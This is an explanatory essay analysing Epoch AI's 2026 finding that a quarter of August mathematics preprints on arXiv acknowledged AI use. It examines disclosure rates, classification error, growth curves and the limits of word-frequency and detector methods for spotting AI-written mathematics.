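# How many mathematics preprints acknowledge AI use: Epoch AI's 2026 count and the evidence around it

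## What is being counted: preprints, AI statements and actual use

The share of new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), a short analysis that Epoch AI published on 18 September 2026. It found that authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution in 6% of papers.

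Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that works to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading, as its director explained in *What is Epoch?* (2025). "AI" here means a large language model (LLM), a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that learns from text and can answer questions, write prose and code, and now prove theorems.

A paper counts toward the 25% only if someone used AI for it and chose to disclose that. A mathematician who relied on an LLM for every lemma but didn't say so is counted the same way as one who has never used an LLM.

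### Preprints and AI statements

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to check it. Most mathematicians post theirs on arXiv (pronounced "archive"). Paul Ginsparg founded the site in 1991, and it now holds more than three million papers in eight subject areas. Posting is free, and volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its subject and has some scholarly value, but nobody at arXiv checks whether the proofs are correct.

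Each paper goes into a category, such as math.CA for classical analysis or math.RT for representation theory, and authors can cross-list it in others. They can also replace it later with a revised version, which may add a mention of AI, so two accurate counts of the same papers can differ if they were made on different dates.

The papers are similar in structure. For example, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026), a representation theory paper dated 21 August, opens with a one-paragraph abstract. The introduction states the conjecture of the title (loosely, that two kinds of collection inside an algebraic structure are equally numerous at every size) and the theorems that settle special cases of it. Six sections of definitions and proofs follow, then three appendices of longer arguments and the references. The paper is about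 sixty pages long.

An AI statement is a passage in which authors say whether and how they used AI, and it has no fixed place in a preprint. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) spent a week opening every new submission in two arXiv categories and found that the statement was typically at the end of the introduction or in a separate acknowledgments or AI section. Enomoto thanks OpenAI and Anthropic for developing the models in the acknowledgments, near the end of the introduction, and refers the reader to a final note on page 59. Enomoto reports only in that note that AI drafted or substantially revised almost all the prose and made essential contributions to most of the proofs. Someone who stopped at the acknowledgments would correctly record that Enomoto used AI but would not know how much.

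De Bie recommends that authors who used no AI also include a statement to that effect, and admits that they sometimes need convincing. Such statements would help anyone counting AI use, because a preprint without one is ambiguous. Its authors may not have used AI, may have used it and seen no reason to mention it, or may have preferred not to mention it.

### What an LLM does for a mathematician

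Mathematicians get much of their help from AI before they have a paper. In the interviews for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the most common use was learning techniques from unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, recalled that this used to mean working through a 500-page textbook without knowing whether any of it would apply. This kind of help may shape an entire paper without being visible in the text.

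*Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026), a guide for students by an MIT professor, covers the later stages. A student can upload a project description, the relevant papers and a draft, and ask for research questions with a motivation and first steps for each. A student who is stuck can list some half-formed ideas and ask which looks most promising. Andrew Sutherland, who wrote several passages of the guide, points out that working out how to generate good examples, and then writing, testing and running the code, might once have been a whole research project, whereas models now do it on request. Etingof thinks this matters because mathematicians constantly skip steps that would be illuminating but take too much work, and AI makes those steps easy.

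In May 2026, Etingof wrote that models were good at imitating well-established arguments but weaker at original ones, and he advised students to be very skeptical of any claimed proof of an open statement. Yet the guide's reading list included a very impressive recent success, AI's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane, and a footnote warned that the advice would very soon be out of date. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science announced in August, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow announced in September.

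Enomoto's closing note gives an example from an ordinary, though rather intense, research project. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed a first conjecture, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quickly found a counterexample. Fable 5 then proposed the conjecture that became the subject of the paper. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proved it for several large families of cases. It also spent seven days rewriting a slow algebra package in a faster programming language. Enomoto chose the directions, supplied a theory that was crucial to some of the arguments, and kept questioning the proofs until he could explain each step.

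LLMs also check proofs, with mixed results. Etingof suggests giving one model's proof to a second model, passing objections between them until they agree, and only then reading it. The guide adds that such agreement is weak evidence, since models can share training data and styles of error. Enomoto ran into this problem when several separate AI reviews missed gaps in two of the paper's arguments. The gaps were found only when GPT-5.6 Sol translated the paper into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The model then repaired the gaps.

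The last use is in writing, which includes proofreading, correcting English, spotting mismatched notation and fixing errors in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. Etingof recommends all of these uses but strongly advises against pasting AI text into a paper. Enomoto let the models write most of the drafts, then spent several weeks reworking the text with them.

### Actual use, acknowledged use and apparent AI writing

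"Used AI" therefore covers everything from a comma to a theorem. Three quantities need separate names.

*Actual use* is all the AI use behind a paper, reported or not. Readers can't determine it from the paper alone, but researchers can be asked about it. Between 17 September and 8 October 2026, Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and neighbouring fields, mostly in the United States. Of these, 227 answered a question about the tasks they use AI for, and those who skipped it mostly use AI very little. Of the 181 who said how they pay for a subscription, 62% use at least some of their own money. AI use was therefore common in this group, but the group is not a random sample. Respondents were reached through departmental mailing lists, conference chats and word of mouth, and Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature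 check.

Even a perfect survey of mathematicians would not give the share of papers made with AI. A mathematician may use AI on one project and not on the next, and a paper counts as AI-assisted if any of its authors used it. If each author has a 30% chance of using AI on a given paper, independently of the others, a paper with three authors has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of being AI-assisted. Independence is a crude assumption because co-authors talk to each other, but the share of papers made with AI can still be well above the share of mathematicians who use it.

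*Acknowledged use*, which Epoch AI counted, is AI use that a paper itself reports. It is far easier to observe than actual use because anyone can look up the statement in the paper. But it also depends on what authors think they should mention. Etingof asks for acknowledgment of creative contributions, such as research directions, examples, code or help with a proof. By that standard, a student who used an LLM only to search the literature and tidy the English would not need to mention it. De Bie agrees that authors often have no obligation to mention language editing, but recommends mentioning it anyway and thinks that reported use probably underestimates actual use.

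Some mathematicians may leave out an AI statement because they are embarrassed by how much they relied on AI. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had found. The respondent said the papers were good for their CV but was not proud of them. We don't know whether those papers include an AI statement.

*Apparent AI writing* is text whose style suggests machine drafting, whether or not the authors report it. Investigators can look for it without relying on authors to be candid. But it is evidence only about the prose, and in mathematics the proof may have a different origin. A student who follows Etingof's advice, taking a proof from an LLM, checking every line and rewriting it from scratch, produces a paper with a great deal of actual use and no apparent AI writing. A mathematician who proves everything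 alone and asks ChatGPT to smooth the English may produce a paper with little actual use and a lot of apparent AI writing. Some people also write like a chatbot without using one. A count of apparent AI writing can therefore overstate or understate actual use.

### How use and disclosure combine

Actual and acknowledged use are tied together by simple arithmetic. Call the share of AI-assisted papers whose authors say so the *disclosure rate*. Then

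**acknowledged share = share of papers using AI × disclosure rate**

This is true by definition, as long as "using AI" means the same thing in both factors and nobody acknowledges AI use that never happened. (A count can still depart from the true acknowledged share if whoever makes it misreads some papers.)

Suppose 100 new papers appear in a month, 40 involved AI use, and 10 of those 40 acknowledge it. The disclosure rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the acknowledged share is 40% × 25% = 10%. A reader who sees only the 10% cannot work out the 40%, because the acknowledged share would also be 10% if only 10 papers involved AI use and all of them acknowledged it, or if all 100 did and one in ten acknowledged it.

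The disclosure rate is also an average over different kinds of use. Suppose 40 of 100 papers used AI, 30 of them only for help with reading or language and 10 for help with the mathematics. If one in ten of the first group and seven in ten of the second mention it, there are 3 + 7 = 10 acknowledgments. If the mix then shifts to 20 and 20 and each group's rate stays the same, there are 2 + 14 = 16. The acknowledged share rises from 10% to 16% and the disclosure rate from 25% to 40%, even though no more papers used AI and authors are no more willing to disclose either kind of use.

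Taken at face value, Epoch AI's figures mean that authors used AI for at least 25% of August's preprints. The rise from 4% in April to 25% in August is a factor of 6.25, which is the growth in use multiplied by the growth in the disclosure rate (the share of preprints made with AI that disclose it). Growth in use could account for the whole rise only if use started low. If the disclosure rate was the same in both months, it must have been at least 25%, since use in August cannot have exceeded 100% of preprints. April's 4% would then correspond to actual use in at most 16% of preprints. If actual use in April 2026 was higher than that, the disclosure rate must have risen too, whether because authors became more candid or because more of them had something large to report.

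## Epoch AI's count of acknowledgments, April to August 2026

Epoch AI estimates the number and types of AI acknowledgments in mathematics papers on arXiv by using language models to analyse the full text of preprints that mention AI, according to *AI adoption and use*, its page listing datasets on the subject.

Epoch AI takes a month's mathematics preprints and keeps the ones that mention AI. A model reads each of these in full, decides whether the authors report using AI themselves, and assigns the use to a type. Epoch AI then divides the number of papers that acknowledge AI use by the month's total number of mathematics preprints to get the share. The page describes this in one sentence, without search terms, model names or error rates. Some of these details could change the result a lot and others hardly at all, and a little arithmetic is enough to tell which.

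### Which papers go in

"Mathematics preprint" has at least two reasonable definitions, depending on whether papers cross-listed from other fields count. A machine learning paper cross-listed in optimisation meets only the broader definition, and its authors may use LLMs quite differently from number theorists. De Bie, who counted AI statements by hand in September, included cross-listings, so anyone comparing that count with Epoch AI's needs to know whether Epoch AI included them too.

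The monthly shares have no sampling error if Epoch AI's models covered every mathematics preprint that mentions AI. Even if they covered only a sample, sampling error could not account for the rise. With only 300 papers a month, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one) would be 1.1 percentage points in April and 2.5 in August. The share rose by 21 points, more than seven times the standard error of the difference. But with a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for April would run from about 2% to 6%, so the increase could be anywhere from about fourfold to more than tenfold.

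Revisions could also have affected the count. Several of the authors whom De Bie emailed in September to ask for an AI statement promised to add one in their first revision. When Epoch AI published its finding on 18 September, April preprints had been online for at least four and a half months and August preprints for at most seven weeks, so April's authors had had much longer to add a statement. If the models were given the latest version of each paper rather than the first, a comparison of first versions would show a steeper rise than Epoch AI reported.

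Epoch AI updated its dataset, *AI use in math research*, on 9 November 2026. Readers can check it for later months and for any changes to the April and August figures.

A share also doesn't reflect growth in the number of papers. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), even though it had just introduced the cap to curb a surge in AI "slop". That figure covers all fields, so it doesn't show how fast mathematics submissions grew. If the number of mathematics preprints rose by 10% between April and August, for example, there would be 27.5 acknowledging papers in August for every 4 in April. Their number would have grown by a factor of 6.9, while the share rose by a factor of 6.25.

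### Finding the papers that mention AI

A word search costs almost nothing, while having a model read a sixty-page paper like Enomoto's costs much more, so it makes sense to search first. The search also prevents some mistakes by removing papers the model might have misread.

However, a paper can mention AI without acknowledging its use, because some papers study AI. A theorem about how quickly a language model's training converges is mathematics, and the paper proving it will mention LLMs throughout even if no AI was used in the work. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found a stark increase in mentions of LLMs in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, and suggested that the biggest effect of LLMs on open academic research so far might be more research about LLMs. Counting such mentions as acknowledgments would give a large and fairly meaningless number.

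Of the 152 papers that De Bie opened, 67 had an AI statement, but in six of those the authors declared that they had used no AI. Counting the statements without reading them would therefore overstate acknowledged use by about 10%.

Authors also have to mention AI when they build on its results. Someone who extends the AI-generated disproof of Erdős's conjecture on distances, for example, will explain where it came from. Other matches have nothing to do with AI. Claude is a common French first name, so a search for it will find the mathematician Claude Chevalley in the bibliographies of many algebra papers. Mathematicians often label references with authors' initials, so an article by Li, Liu and Ma becomes "LLM". A model that reads the whole paper should have little trouble with any of these cases, which is a good reason to use one rather than the search alone.

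Papers the search misses are a worse problem, because no later step can recover them. De Bie reports that some authors refuse to name the model they used. A search for product names alone would miss their papers, but adding general terms such as "AI" and "language model" would catch most of them. A list of product names also goes out of date within months. A search using a list from 2024 would still find Enomoto's paper, because the names Claude and GPT are still in use, but it would miss a paper that names only a new company's model.

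Even a good list of search terms will miss some acknowledgments. An author might write that "a computer assistant suggested the proof of Lemma 3.2", or put the AI statement in the comments field of the arXiv listing or with the code, where a search of the paper won't find it. Other acknowledgments name tools that people don't think of as AI. Grammarly and DeepL, which many mathematicians use to polish or translate their English, now use language models. An author who thanks DeepL has, strictly speaking, acknowledged AI use, possibly without knowing it.

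### What counts as a substantial research contribution

AI includes more than LLMs, and in some sciences the difference is large. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge LLM use, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools like the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Mathematicians have no equally popular specialised tool, though a few train neural networks to look for patterns in tables of knots or curves. A count of AI acknowledgments in mathematics is therefore probably very close to a count of LLM acknowledgments.

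The type of use matters much more. Abrishami gives 25% as the share of August preprints that acknowledge AI use, and 6% for those "crediting AI with a substantial research contribution". The 6% is most naturally read as a share of all August preprints too. On that reading, 24% of the acknowledging papers credit AI with a substantial contribution (6/25, or between 22% and 27% allowing for rounding), and another 19% of all preprints acknowledge lesser use. If the 6% were a share of the acknowledging papers only, just 1.5% of all preprints would credit AI with a substantial contribution.

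On the natural reading, a larger share of preprints in August credited AI with a substantial part in the research than acknowledged any AI use in April.

Abrishami's phrase sets a fairly high bar, and De Bie's hand count supports this. Of the 61 papers in which De Bie found an acknowledgment of AI use, 53 (87%) reported using it for the mathematics, and eight only for language, typesetting or figures. Epoch AI's figure is 24%. The counts cover different months and mixes of subjects, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap. Most of the mathematical help that authors report must fall short of what Epoch AI calls substantial.

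The exact line is harder to draw. Enomoto's paper clearly falls on one side and a literature search on the other, but two careful mathematicians could disagree about cases in between. For example, a model might find a counterexample to the authors' first conjecture, after which they state and prove a better one by themselves. It might also write the program that checks a conjecture in the first thousand cases, or prove a technical lemma that fills two pages out of forty and would have taken the authors a week.

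The wording of acknowledgments often makes a paper harder to categorize. De Bie points out that "proofreading" is vague because it can mean checking the mathematics or checking the language. Thanks to a chatbot "for helpful discussions" could refer to a forgotten definition or to the main idea of the paper. The category also depends on how much credit authors give AI, which may not match how much it did.

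The 6% is less certain than the 25% because it depends on judging whether AI's contribution was substantial, which is a matter of degree. Whether authors report any AI use is close to a yes-or-no question.

### How fast the share grew

If the share grew by the same factor every month, the 6.25-fold increase over four months implies a monthly factor of about 1.58, the fourth root of 6.25. The increase equals log₂ 6.25 ≈ 2.64 doublings, so the share doubled about every 1.5 months.

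Rounding makes the growth factor uncertain, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller percentage. The published 4% could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%. The factor could be as low as 24.5/4.5 ≈ 5.4, with a doubling time of 1.6 months, or as high as 25.5/3.5 ≈ 7.3, with a doubling time of 1.4 months.

The share cannot keep doubling every month and a half. At that rate, it would rise from its August level to 50% around the start of October and 100% by the middle of November.

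A better measure is the odds, which are the share of papers that acknowledge AI divided by the share that do not. In April the odds were 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. In August they were 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. That is an eightfold increase, or three doublings in four months. The odds can keep doubling without pushing the share past 100%. If they double at a steady rate, the share follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly exponential at first and flattens as it approaches its ceiling. Researchers often use this curve to describe how a new technology or habit spreads.

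The ceiling need not be 100%, because some mathematicians will not use AI and others will use it without mentioning it. If the ceiling is *K* and the acknowledged share is *s*, then *s*/(*K* − *s*) grows by a constant factor. If *K* is 50%, this ratio goes from 4/46 in April to 25/25 in August, when the share is already half the ceiling.

The table gives four paths that all pass through 4% in April and 25% in August. Only those two figures come from Epoch AI, and the rest are calculated.

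| Path (share in %) | May | June | July | September | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same factor every month | 6.3 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 39.5 | 62.5 | 156.3 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 6.5 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 35.9 | 48.5 | 72.7 |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 6.9 | 11.4 | 17.6 | 32.4 | 38.6 | 46.0 |
| Straight line | 9.3 | 14.5 | 19.8 | 30.3 | 35.5 | 46.0 |

The three curved paths stay within two percentage points of each other from April to August, so they would be indistinguishable even with very accurate figures for May, June and July. By October they differ by 24 points. A forecast from the two published figures therefore rests mostly on a guess about the ceiling. The "doubling time of 1.5 months" is best treated as a description of April to August, and it may not describe even that period well, since the same endpoints would fit a share that stayed near 5% until July and then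 jumped.

### What misread papers do to the figures

Any automated count misses some papers that acknowledge AI use and wrongly includes some that don't, and these mistakes affect small and large shares quite differently. The procedure here is the word search and the model together. Its *sensitivity* is the proportion of acknowledging papers that it catches, and its *specificity* is the proportion of other papers that it correctly leaves out.

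The measured share is made up of the acknowledging papers that the procedure catches and the other papers that it wrongly includes:

**measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)**

Solving for the true share gives

**true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. "True share" here means the share of preprints that actually acknowledge AI use, not the share whose authors used AI.

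Suppose the sensitivity were 90% and the specificity 99%, which are illustrative values and not Epoch AI's. The correction would lower April's 4% to (0.04 − 0.01)/0.89, or 3.4%, and raise August's 25% to (0.25 − 0.01)/0.89, or 27%.

Out of 1,000 April preprints, about 34 actually acknowledge AI use. The procedure identifies 30 of them but also wrongly includes 1% of the other 966, or about 10 papers, so a quarter of the 40 papers it counts don't acknowledge AI use. Out of 1,000 August preprints, about 270 acknowledge AI use. The procedure identifies 243 of them and wrongly includes 1% of the other 730, or about 7 papers, so only about 3% of the 250 papers it counts don't acknowledge AI use. In August, the 27 papers it misses affect the count more than the 7 it wrongly includes.

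Growth has a simpler formula. Write *f* for the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. If the error rates are the same in both months, the true growth factor is

**(0.25 − *f*) / (0.04 − *f*)**

Sensitivity cancels out, so a procedure that misses half of all acknowledgments in both April and August still gives the correct relative growth. False positives, however, make that growth look slower than it was. The figures below assume 90% sensitivity.

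| False positive rate | True share, April | True share, August | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4% | 27.8% | 6.3 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 7.0 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 27.0% | 8.0 |
| 2% | 2.3% | 26.1% | 11.5 |
| 3% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 22.0 |

The August figure barely changes, but the April figure falls by three quarters. A false positive rate of 4% would account for the entire April figure, because the procedure would flag 4% of papers even if none acknowledged AI use.

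The lower rows are probably too pessimistic for a procedure that starts with a word search. If one in ten of the non-acknowledging papers mentions AI and the model misreads 5% of those, only 0.5% of the non-acknowledging papers end up in the count. But using two stages lowers sensitivity, because each stage can miss acknowledging papers. If the search finds 95% of them and the model recognises 95% of the ones it reads, the procedure catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

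These estimates assume that the error rates stayed constant, but they may have changed. As AI became a bigger topic among mathematicians, more papers presumably mentioned it for reasons other than acknowledging its use, which gave the model more chances to produce false positives. The effect would be small. If the false positive rate rose from 0.5% in April to 2% in August, the growth factor would be 6.7 instead of 7.0.

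A change in sensitivity would matter more. The earliest authors to acknowledge AI might do so in half a sentence, while later authors might copy a heading and standard wording from other papers, making their acknowledgments easier for both the search and the model to find. If sensitivity rose from 60% to 90% with no false positives, the true shares would be 6.7% and 27.8%, and the growth factor would drop to 4.2.

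This kind of error damages Epoch AI's comparison the most, but its effect is limited. For the true share to have stayed flat at 27.8%, the procedure would have had to catch only about 14% of acknowledgments in April. It is hard to imagine a sensible search missing so many in April and so few four months later. Acknowledgments therefore did become much more common, though the increase could easily be fourfold or eightfold rather than sixfold.

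The 6% figure is more sensitive to classification errors. The models labelled the AI contribution substantial in 24% of the acknowledging papers. If they correctly label 90% of substantial contributions but also label 10% of lesser ones as substantial, the formula gives a true figure of (0.24 − 0.10)/0.80, or 17.5% of acknowledging papers, which is 4.4% of all preprints. If those rates are instead 70% and 3%, the true figure is 31% of acknowledging papers, or 7.8% of all preprints. Both pairs of rates are plausible for a judgment on which mathematicians would disagree.

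### How to check the labels

People have to read some of the papers, possibly hundreds, to learn the error rates. If someone checks 100 papers that have no acknowledgment and the procedure got every one right, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. That upper 95% limit comes from a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of error-free cases. With a 3% false positive rate, April's true share would be about 1%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 papers without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.5% takes 600.

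A quicker way to check for false positives is to reread only the papers that the procedure counted, about 40 out of 1,000 April preprints. One person could read their AI statements in an afternoon and count how many were wrongly included.

Missed acknowledgments take more work to find because they are scattered among the papers that nobody flagged. De Bie has done some of this work by publishing the full list of 152 papers with the AI statement, if any, in each. Epoch AI, or anyone with a similar procedure, could run their procedure on those papers and compare the results. If it found 55 of the 61 acknowledgments, its sensitivity would be about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 95%. The test would have to use the papers as De Bie saw them in September, since some authors may have added a statement after getting De Bie's email. It would also not measure sensitivity in April,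 when acknowledgments were rarer and their wording may have been less settled. Someone would have to check a few hundred April preprints by hand to measure that.

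## Traces of AI in the text of mathematics papers

Even a perfect count of acknowledgments would miss authors who used AI without acknowledging it. But LLMs tend to use certain wording, which can be looked for in any paper, whether or not it discloses AI use. Some researchers compare word frequencies across thousands of papers, some run a trained detector on each paper, and some add up stylistic quirks into a score. All of these methods measure apparent AI writing, and all are difficult to apply to mathematics.

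### Word frequencies across many papers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, certain words, most famously "delve", became much more common in scientific abstracts. Many people wrote "delve" before then, so finding it in one paper doesn't prove AI use, but a large increase in such words across thousands of papers lets researchers estimate how much of the text a language model wrote or edited.

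Suppose a word appears in a share *p* of the sentences that people write and a share *q* of the sentences that an LLM has written or reworked. If a fraction α of this month's sentences are LLM-modified, the word should appear in a share *f* of all sentences, where

**f = (1 − α) × p + α × q**

and so

**α = (f − p) / (q − p)**

This is a mixture model, which treats the month's text as a blend of two sources in unknown proportions. If *p* is 1%, *q* is 6% and the word appears in 1.4% of sentences, then α = 0.4/5, or 8%.

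The model is little use for judging a single sentence. Out of 10,000 sentences, the 9,200 human ones would contain the word 92 times and the 800 LLM-modified ones 48 times. A sentence containing the word therefore has about a 34% chance (48 in 140) of being LLM-modified, which is far too low to justify accusing anyone. The 8% estimate for the whole month could still be quite accurate.

A single word is too unreliable in practice, so researchers use a large vocabulary. They work out the probability of each sentence's combination of words in human text, *P*(*s*), and in LLM text, *Q*(*s*). Then they choose the α that makes the month's sentences most probable overall, by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)*P*(*s*) + α*Q*(*s*)] over all of them.

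Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), applied this approach to 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They learned human word frequencies from papers written in 2020 and generated LLM text for comparison. They tested the model on mixtures of human and LLM sentences from 2022, in which the LLM share ranged from 0% to 25%, and its estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

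By September 2024, they estimated that LLMs had substantially modified 7.7% of the sentences in mathematics abstracts and 4.1% of those in introductions. In computer science the figures were 22.5% and 19.6%. (The paper's summary says "up to 9%" for mathematics and the Nature journals together, but the 9% comes from the Nature journals.)

Even the 7.7% is probably too high. The same method gave 2.5% for mathematics in November 2022, though ChatGPT was not released until the last day of that month. Liang and colleagues note that the 2.5% matches the false positive rate in their tests. Subtracting it leaves about 5% for abstracts. For introductions it would leave less than 2%, which is smaller than the method's largest error in testing. So as of late 2024 there was decent evidence of some LLM writing in mathematics abstracts, but hardly any evidence of it in introductions.

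These estimates are also shares of sentences, whereas Epoch AI's count gives the share of papers that acknowledge AI use. A 5% share of sentences could mean that an LLM rewrote all of one abstract in twenty, or a tenth of the sentences in half of all abstracts. The estimates leave out light use, because Liang and colleagues count a sentence only if the changes go beyond basic spelling and grammar.

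This method is hard to extend to 2026 because models change their vocabulary. TechRadar's *The disguise becomes part of the answer key* reported a word count in which "delve" appeared in 2.75% of abstracts in 2024 but only 0.12% of those from the first part of 2026. This is probably because newer models use the word less or authors have learned to delete it, not because researchers have stopped using LLMs. In the example above, suppose that newer models put the telltale word in 3% of sentences instead of 6%. Then a true α of 20% gives *f* = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%, the same result that an α of 8% gave with the old model. An analyst who kept the old value of *q* would miss more than half of the LLM text.

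Human vocabulary changes too. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, which would raise *p*. If people now used the word in 1.2% of their own sentences, the first estimate would drop from 8% to about 4%.

A study reported by TechRadar counted AI-associated words in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026 in three fields. These words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. In mathematics they rose from 0.9 to 1.3, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Fırat Mıhcı, who did the study, founded HumanizeMy.ai, a company whose name suggests he has a stake in the conclusion that AI text is getting harder to spot.

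Mıhcı used mathematics as a control group, treating it as a field unaffected by AI. That was reasonable for 2023 but not for 2026, when Abrishami found acknowledgments of AI use in a quarter of August's preprints. The lack of a rise in mathematics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because mathematics abstracts are short and the words Mıhcı counted are rare in them. If a third of the abstracts were mathematical, split evenly between the periods before and after ChatGPT, and averaged 100 words, a rise of nearly half in the word rate would mean about 28 occurrences before and 41 after. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large, so the comparison could have missed such a rise.

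### Detectors for single papers

A detector gives a verdict on one document. Many detectors work by asking an LLM how predictable the text is, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explained in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). The usual measure is *perplexity*. If the LLM gives the successive words of a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

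**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)**

Four words with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If the last word instead has a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity rises to about 11. LLMs mostly produce probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. People's word choices are more erratic, and some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability of the words varies across a text.

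Callison-Burch points out that text from an LLM's own training data is also unusually predictable to it. This may explain a result the science blogger Janelle Shane got in late 2022, when a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from Shane's 2019 book. The problem could also affect arXiv papers, which are freely available and a natural source of training data. Mathematicians also repeat standard definitions almost word for word, so a passage can be highly predictable because it is correct and conventional.

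Other detectors learn to distinguish human from AI text by training on examples. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) describes how the company Pangram builds its detector, and discloses that Pangram provided $5,000 in credits for the analysis. Training starts with text that people certainly wrote, such as articles from before 2020. An LLM then writes a counterpart to each passage. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's version of the exercise, the LLM gets the paper's title, the section name and the first 60 words, and writes about 550 more in the same scholarly register. The two passages in each pair share a subject but differ in who wrote them, so a neural network trained on many pairs has to learn style rather than topic. Pangram then runs the network on unseen human text, adds the passages it misclassified to the training data, and trains it again.

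Jabarian and Imas argue in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that anyone using a detector has to consider both its false positive rate and its false negative rate (the proportion of AI text it classifies as human).

Epoch AI measured both rates for three commercial detectors in an analysis that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July. The human text was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists with papers on arXiv. Three frontier models then wrote new passages, some from a prompt of a few words and others in the style of a real author after seeing five of that author's passages. These are the results for scientific writing.

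| Detector | Human passages called AI | AI passages missed, short prompt | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 165 | 1 of 99 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 1 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

The detectors almost never labeled a human scientist's writing as AI-generated, and they caught nearly everything that a model wrote in its default style. They missed about a quarter of the passages in which a model imitated a particular scientist, but only 1% to 5% of imitated fiction. The worst single result was for scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro, where Pangram missed 48%, though that is only 16 of 33 passages.

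A mathematician could do roughly what Epoch AI did in the imitation test, without meaning to deceive anyone, by uploading three earlier papers and asking for an introduction "in the same style as these". But the test doesn't cover manual editing or paraphrasing tools, and it used 500-word passages, mostly prose. There were no false positives on 165 human passages, but by the rule of three from the discussion of Epoch AI's labels, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

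Rewriting AI text by hand may hide it from detectors less well than expected. NPR describes a June 2026 study in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* that tested four detectors on 160 academic papers. Forty of the papers were AI text that a person had rewritten, and Pangram, the most consistently accurate of the four detectors, flagged 37 of them as AI. With so few papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

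The share of papers flagged as containing AI text depends as much on what is counted as on the detector. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that almost half of recent arXiv economics papers had at least one 300-word stretch that Pangram classified as AI. In a long paper, that stretch could be a single paragraph that an author asked a chatbot to tidy up. Counting every paper with at least one flagged stretch also makes false positives more likely in longer papers. If a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand human-written stretches, about 3% of entirely human papers with 30 stretches each will have at least one flagged (1 − 0.999³⁰). Almost no papers from 2022 in Goldsmith-Pinkham's data had any flagged text, so the real error rate must be lower than in this example, at least for economics.

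### Why formulas get in the way

Error rates from economics or general science may not carry over to mathematics. The clearest warning comes from unslop (2026), which makes a free AI detector and ran it on 12,750 arXiv papers. The sample included about 25 papers a month from each of ten fields from January 2023 to July 2026, plus 2,000 control papers from 2021 and 2022. unslop scored the full body of each paper's first version, to exclude text added in later revisions, and set the threshold to flag exactly 0.4% of the control papers.

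Over the twelve months to July 2026, the detector flagged 65% of computer science papers, 47% of economics and finance papers, 31% of statistics papers, and 0.7% of mathematics papers.

That 0.7% is two papers out of about 300. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the detector would flag about one paper in 300 by mistake even if no mathematician had ever used an LLM. It therefore found essentially no AI writing in mathematics, at a time when thousands of mathematicians had access to models that write fluent proofs.

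Part of the gap between unslop's figures of 65% and 0.7% may be real. The 2024 figures from Liang and colleagues suggest that mathematicians were slower than computer scientists to start using LLMs for writing. But their figures for abstracts differ between the two fields by a factor of three, while unslop's differ by a factor of more than ninety.

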